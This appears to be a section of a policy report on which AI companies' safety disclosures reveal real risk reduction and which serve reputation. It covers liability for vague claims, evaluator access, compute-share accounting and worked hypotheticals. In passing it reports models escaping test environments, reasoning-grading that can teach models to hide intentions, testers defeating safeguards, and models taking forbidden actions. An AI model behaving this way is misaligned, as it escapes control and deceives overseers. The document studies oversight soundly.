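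Investors and the SEC have both used such rules on safety claims before. In January 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC later alleged that Vale had obtained fraudulent certificates of the dam's stability and misled investors about safety, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, which was a modest sum for one of the world's largest mining companies and came too late to protect the people living below the dam.

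Securities law also protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. It covers a false claim only if a reasonable investor would care about it. If a company hid a danger to the public that was unlikely to affect its share price, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

### Why vague claims escape

A court can punish a false claim only if the claim is definite enough to be proved false. American judges use the term "puffery" for boasts that are too general for anyone to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court used the term in rejecting a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer, over general statements about integrity and compliance. The government had found serious compliance failures at Cigna, but the company had promised nothing definite in those statements.

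The same reasoning would protect much of what AI companies say about safety:

| Possible claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | Almost nothing, since any company can name something it did for safety |
| "We test our models thoroughly" | Very little testing, and even then people could argue about "thoroughly" |
| "Outside testers finished their work before launch" | A later date on the testers' report |
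| "No tester has defeated this safeguard" | A record of one tester who did |

Showcases are even better protected, because they usually don't state the reassuring claim. The FTC can act on implied claims, but it would have to show that reasonable viewers took a film about, say, a clinic in Nairobi as a statement about weapons or stolen models. The experiments on good news about AI suggest that most viewers would not take it that way.

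Liability can therefore push companies to make vaguer claims. Suppose a company makes 20 specific safety claims, each with a 1% chance of an honest mistake that would cost it $10 million. Its expected penalty is $2 million. Replacing all 20 claims with "safety is our priority" would cut the expected penalty to nearly zero, but readers would learn much less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies with good reputations may also stop talking when penalties rise.

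SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the risk that penalties for false reports will also discourage true ones, though a dishonest company can falsely claim good faith. Mandatory reporting reduces the risk more, because a company that must publish the date and result of each outside test can't protect itself by saying nothing.

### Rules that companies can satisfy on paper

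Compulsory reports can also lead to means-ends decoupling. SB 53 requires a framework but doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could comply fully without making its models any safer. Paperwork can leave staff less time to look for dangers that the reports don't cover.

The mine and carbon laws seem to have avoided the worst of this because they required figures for the harm itself. A company can improve its description of a safety process just by writing it better, but it is difficult to keep an injury count down for long without preventing injuries. For AI regulators, the closest equivalent to an injury count is reports of actual incidents, such as models escaping their test environments. Regulators need to read these reports carefully, because a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks.

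### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Outside testers face a version of the problem in Gujarat. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can't do the work unless companies give it access. It has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

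Anthropic's power over METR has varied. The company could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Together with METR's criticisms in May and November, this is fair evidence that dependence has not made METR deferential. But an unused veto can still affect reviews if evaluators soften their wording in advance or a company invites only those it expects to be polite.

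The experiment in Gujarat suggests it might help if a regulator chose the evaluator, paid for the work from a fee on every developer, and had a second team repeat some of the tests. The company couldn't cancel a check of its computing power halfway through. It could still ask to keep sensitive details out of the public version of the report, but someone else would decide whether its reasons were good enough.

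## Which disclosures tell risk reduction from legitimacy-seeking

A regulator that could choose the evaluator and pay for the work would still have to decide what the company should disclose. Companies already publish a good deal about their showcases, but most of it would read the same whether or not the project made anyone safer. A disclosure is useful if a company would gladly publish it when its project lowered risk, but would find it damaging or embarrassing when the project only earned approval.

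### Deriving the test

Suppose a disclosure would earn a company $10 million of goodwill. Preparing it costs $1 million, and bad contents would cost a further $50 million in lost trust. If the project lowers risk, the chance of bad contents is 10%, so the company expects to pay $6 million and publishes. If the project only earns approval, the chance is 60%, so the company expects to pay $31 million and keeps quiet. The disclosure therefore meets Spence's condition for telling the two companies apart:

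preparation + (chance of bad contents if the project lowers risk × loss) < reward < preparation + (chance of bad contents if it only earns approval × loss)

A list of partners fails this test because it is very unlikely to contain anything damaging, so careful and careless companies alike would publish it. The potential for embarrassment isn't enough either. Publishing executives' travel expenses might embarrass a company, but it would embarrass a careful company about as much as a careless one.

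The test also depends on managers deciding whether to publish before they can read the contents, since otherwise they can publish in good years and skip the bad ones. It also depends on others being able to check the contents, or managers can make them up.

Most companies probably want both approval and lower risk, so the test measures a project's results rather than its managers' motives.

### Eight disclosures

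| Disclosure | What it reveals | How a company could game it | Does a frontier company publish it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety spending and compute as a share of the total, with a fixed definition** | How much safety gets when money and chips are scarce | Relabel product work as safety; leave out rented computers | Partly: Anthropic has given safety's share of its research computing for one week |
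| **Payments against pledges** | Whether the money arrives, and when | Value its own products at list price; count old grants again | Partly: the OpenAI Foundation reports what it pays, but its $25 billion pledge has no date |
| **Success measures set in advance** | Whether the project did what it was meant to do | Pick an easy target, or set many and mention the ones it hit | Partly: safety frameworks set thresholds, but companies can revise them |
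| **Negative results** | What failed, and how selective the good news is | Publish harmless failures; never run the worrying test | Partly: model reports include some failures, but apparently not a full list of tests |
| **Launches delayed or changed on safety grounds** | Whether safety staff can affect a profitable decision | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision | Occasionally: Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview |
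| **Incidents, with dates of discovery and publication** | How quickly the company finds and admits faults | Look less hard; record the discovery late | Partly: accounts of single incidents, but apparently no complete log |
| **Assessors' terms of access and right to publish** | How much an outside verdict is worth | Invite polite assessors; allow too little time | Partly: OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their terms in a 2026 survey |
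| **Reasons for each weakened commitment** | Whether the company learned something or found the promise expensive | Give a reason that nobody can check | Sometimes: Anthropic explained why it dropped its promise to pause |

No frontier company seems to publish any of the eight disclosures in full, so an outsider can't yet use them to rank companies with much confidence. Some of the partial disclosures are still informative.

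OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers need its approval to publish pre-launch results, and that it has the final say over its system cards. Google DeepMind keeps the final say over its equivalent documents. A company that expected good results would lose little by giving up that power, though both companies may use it sparingly.

In the same survey, Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The summary in the model's documentation did not mention them. Small changes are probably harmless, but a company could game its test results by making larger ones, so a test report should identify the exact version tested.

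OpenAI also disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. Such grading can teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. Few outsiders could have discovered the mistake, so disclosing it counts in OpenAI's favour. Knowing when staff found it would help outsiders judge how promptly the company disclosed it.

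News reports are a poor substitute for a company's own log of delayed launches and interrupted work. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's framework. The report comes from a small news site and is unconfirmed. If true, it would be good evidence that the framework can stop expensive work.

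### What companies spend on safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the best current figure for a frontier company, but it covers only one week.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

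A low share of computing spent on safety research does not necessarily mean little effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. That is a fair point, since a good researcher can learn a lot from a small model. But a company could use it to excuse almost any figure, so it would be useful to disclose the number of safety staff and their budget as well.

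Turning the 6% into money takes some guesswork. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing in three months. The company's entire computing bill for 2023 was $433 million. Anthropic could therefore truthfully describe the same safety work as a very large budget or as a small share of its research and development computing.

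Outsiders can't easily work out a better figure for safety spending from company accounts. Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs. The breakdown has no separate category for safety, and for Anthropic the available data aren't detailed enough to separate out even staff costs.

Staffing figures are even rougher. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that investment in safety roles appeared negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, the column counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

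Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined. Including another 370 people who build filters or investigate misuse would double the share. The companies could settle this, but when the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff were on their safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety.

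### One company, four percentages

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard way to report computing. Their purpose is to help outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same report would show how much goes to safety. They illustrate it with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing power | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
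| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Suppose all the research with minimal effect on capabilities is safety research. The company could say that safety uses 4% of its total computing, or, by leaving out customers, classifiers and idle chips, 6% of its research computing (4 ÷ 68). If it counted classifiers as safety, it could say 8% of the total. If it also counted them as research, it could say 11% of research computing (8 ÷ 72). All four statements would be true. A company that switched from the strictest definition to the loosest could report that safety's share had almost tripled, even if it hadn't changed how it used any of its chips.

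Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to be robust to this kind of relabelling. It counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, because mistaking capabilities work for harmless work would do more damage than the reverse. The rule would understate the safety effort of a company whose safety research also improves its products, as much good safety research does, but companies would find it hard to inflate their reported safety effort.

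Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error, which an outside auditor would verify. Each report would also describe about 30 of the projects the company classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that computing, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Either way, someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

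The two researchers don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to evade it, which might, for instance, run work on computers outside the reported total. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, auditors could easily confirm a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, the change in their example, but not a rise in safety work from 4% to 6%.

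### Proposals for making companies report

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put these figures where false reporting carries a penalty, first in the frameworks that California requires and then in financial reports. Several other proposals would use money or law to get similar information.

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Axios (2025) reported that, to qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than in the previous year and publish its findings. The publication rule is useful, but the spending rule doesn't account for security's share of the budget. A company that raised its security research spending from $100 million to $101 million while doubling its total budget would meet the spending rule, although security's share would have almost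 halved.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) later proposed confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on how far AI is automating AI research and how well people oversee it. Companies would have four business days to report a material change. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) notes that the framework would give Washington a closer look at how companies build new models. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on officials to act on the reports.

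A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also require independent verification of monthly safety reports. A legal limit would force the state to define what counts towards the share, which would make the figures easier to compare, but it would also give companies a much stronger reason to relabel their work.

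### A disease programme that keeps its promise

Suppose an AI company promises $100 million a year for five years to find treatments for kidney disease. After two years it announces that it has spent $200 million, exactly as promised. The disclosures give a fuller account:

| | What the company announced | What the disclosures add |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $200 million | $70 million in cash for laboratories, $40 million for publicity, and $90 million in credits for the company's own models, which cost it $18 million to supply |
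| **Results** | Twelve promising drug candidates | The target was two in human trials; one got there, ten failed and one is still in the laboratory |
| **Additionality** | A first for the field | Another laboratory was about a year behind with a similar drug |
| **The company's own systems** | "A responsible approach to powerful AI" | No spending on their safety; testers got past the research model's safeguards in 3 of 20 attempts |

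The programme cost the company $128 million rather than $200 million, and publicity accounted for 31% of the actual cost. Some of the publicity money may have gone to recruiting patients for the trial, so a large publicity budget isn't damning in itself. The company could show this by disclosing how much it spent on recruitment and how much on advertisements in cities where legislators work.

The ten failures shouldn't count against the programme either. Most drug candidates fail, and publishing the failures saves other laboratories from repeating them. The programme missed its target but may have brought a treatment forward by a year. That could matter a great deal to patients if the drug works, which won't be known until the trial is finished.

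The disclosures make the programme look worse on risk. It has done nothing to reduce the danger from the company's systems, and the research model may have added to it. It is unclear how much, because with only 20 attempts, the safeguards' true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

Suppose the publicity had led legislators to lower their estimate of the probability of a serious accident from 10% to 8%. Since the programme did not lower the risk, it would have given the company at least two percentage points of reputational cover. If the disclosures brought the legislators' estimate back up to 10%, most or all of that cover would disappear, but the laboratories would keep their money.

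### A safety team that doesn't get its chips

Suppose a company promises its safety team 10% of its research computing for three years. The promise covers whatever chips the company has each year, unlike OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. At the end of the third year, the company announces that the team's computing has doubled.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips for research** | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
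| **Chips the safety team used** | 10,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| **The team's share** | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| **Share without work that also improved products** | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The announcement is true, but the company broke its promise in the second year and was 20,000 chips short in the third. A reader who saw only these figures might dismiss the team as reputational cover.

Before starting, the team set itself the goal of halving the rate at which the company's model takes forbidden actions. It met that goal in the third year, cutting the newest model's rate from 6 in 10,000 tasks to 3 with everything else about the model held constant. If the test resembles real use, the team made the model safer.

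The company's total risk may still have grown. In the first year, an older model handled a million tasks a day and took forbidden actions in 4 of every 10,000, or 400 a day. The new model has a lower rate but handles three million tasks a day, so it takes 900 forbidden actions a day, more than double the earlier total. Without the safety team's work it would take 1,800, so the company can still say that the team halved the problem.

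Other disclosures help show how much influence the team has. It asked managers to delay three launches. They agreed to delay one by six weeks and refused the other two requests, explaining only one refusal. Staff discovered a serious fault on 3 May and fixed it by 20 May, but the company did not disclose it until 20 September. Security concerns could justify silence until the fault was fixed, but not for the next four months, during which the company launched a new product.

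An outsider could reasonably conclude that the team reduces risk and that managers often put other things first. The disclosures can't show whether the missing 20,000 chips would have made much difference, or whether the forbidden actions in the test resemble the ones that could cause a disaster.

The disease programme was paid in full and on schedule but did not make the company's systems safer. The safety team did make them safer, even though the company broke its funding pledge. Payment records therefore don't show whether a project reduces risk, and an outsider who checked only those records would have wrongly judged the disease programme to be the better safety measure.

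### Disclosures that are weak evidence

**Headline sums** mostly show that a company is rich. They leave out how long the payments will take, how much is given as the company's own products, and what share of the budget they represent.

**Partner lists** show which organizations accepted an AI company's offer. A hospital or software company may join for free access to a good model, and a careless AI company with an equally good model could attract the same partners. The list would be more informative if each partner said what it had checked and whether it could publish unfavorable results.

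**Paper counts** depend heavily on what a company chooses to publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. Finke warned that the count is a doubtful measure of how much safety research the companies do.

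Readers of Finke's analysis found further problems. It had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic website. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share, and all three companies withhold most of their research on making language models more capable, which can inflate theirs. If a company that publishes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year stopped publishing the capabilities papers, safety's share would rise from 20% to 100% even though the company did no more safety research.

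**Statements of principle** are easy to make, so a company's conduct on legislation is a better guide. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and arguably makes dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. Anthropic might have thought that only a modest bill could pass. Even so, readers can compare a draft bill with its rivals clause by clause, which they can't do with a declaration that safety comes first.

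The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw similar gaps at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between leaders' reassuring messages and the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Statements of principle do have one use, because staff and critics can quote them when a company violates them.

### Careful companies that fail and skilled ones that pass

A young company may fail the test because it has little history to disclose. It has made few pledges, delayed no launches and perhaps had no incidents. Reporting also takes up a larger share of a small company's staff time. If the eight disclosures took four people's time, that would be a tenth of the workforce at a company with 40 staff, but less than 0.1% at one with 5,000.

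A company may have good or bad reasons for not disclosing its work. Wang and colleagues counted only published work when they scored companies on the White House commitments, and they acknowledge that a company may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with a government. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Those companies may be more careful, but they also have more staff to document their work, which could help explain their scores.

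A skilled company may learn to make legitimacy-seeking look like risk reduction. It can choose success measures it is sure to meet, disclose minor incidents promptly and postpone a launch that was already late. Dean and Larsen warn that figures can shift in a company's favor without anybody lying, as staff gradually learn which label makes a project look better.

The test can become much less informative if companies learn how to pass it. Suppose 30 of 100 imaginary projects lower risk, and 18 of those 30 pass the test, along with 7 of the other 70. A project that passes then has a 72% chance of lowering risk (18 in 25), and one that fails has a 16% chance (12 in 75). A failure is therefore a reason for further questions, but it doesn't prove that the project is cover. If companies learn the test well enough that 28 of the 70 ineffective projects pass, a project that passes has only a 39%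 chance of lowering risk (18 in 46), not much higher than the 30% chance before the test.

Evaluators can slow this decline by choosing some records at random and asking for the originals, such as the computing log or the email that requested a delay. A company can prepare one flattering report fairly easily, but it is much harder to keep thousands of ordinary records consistent with that report. Small and secretive companies could show the same records to an evaluator in confidence, which would also spare them most of the writing.
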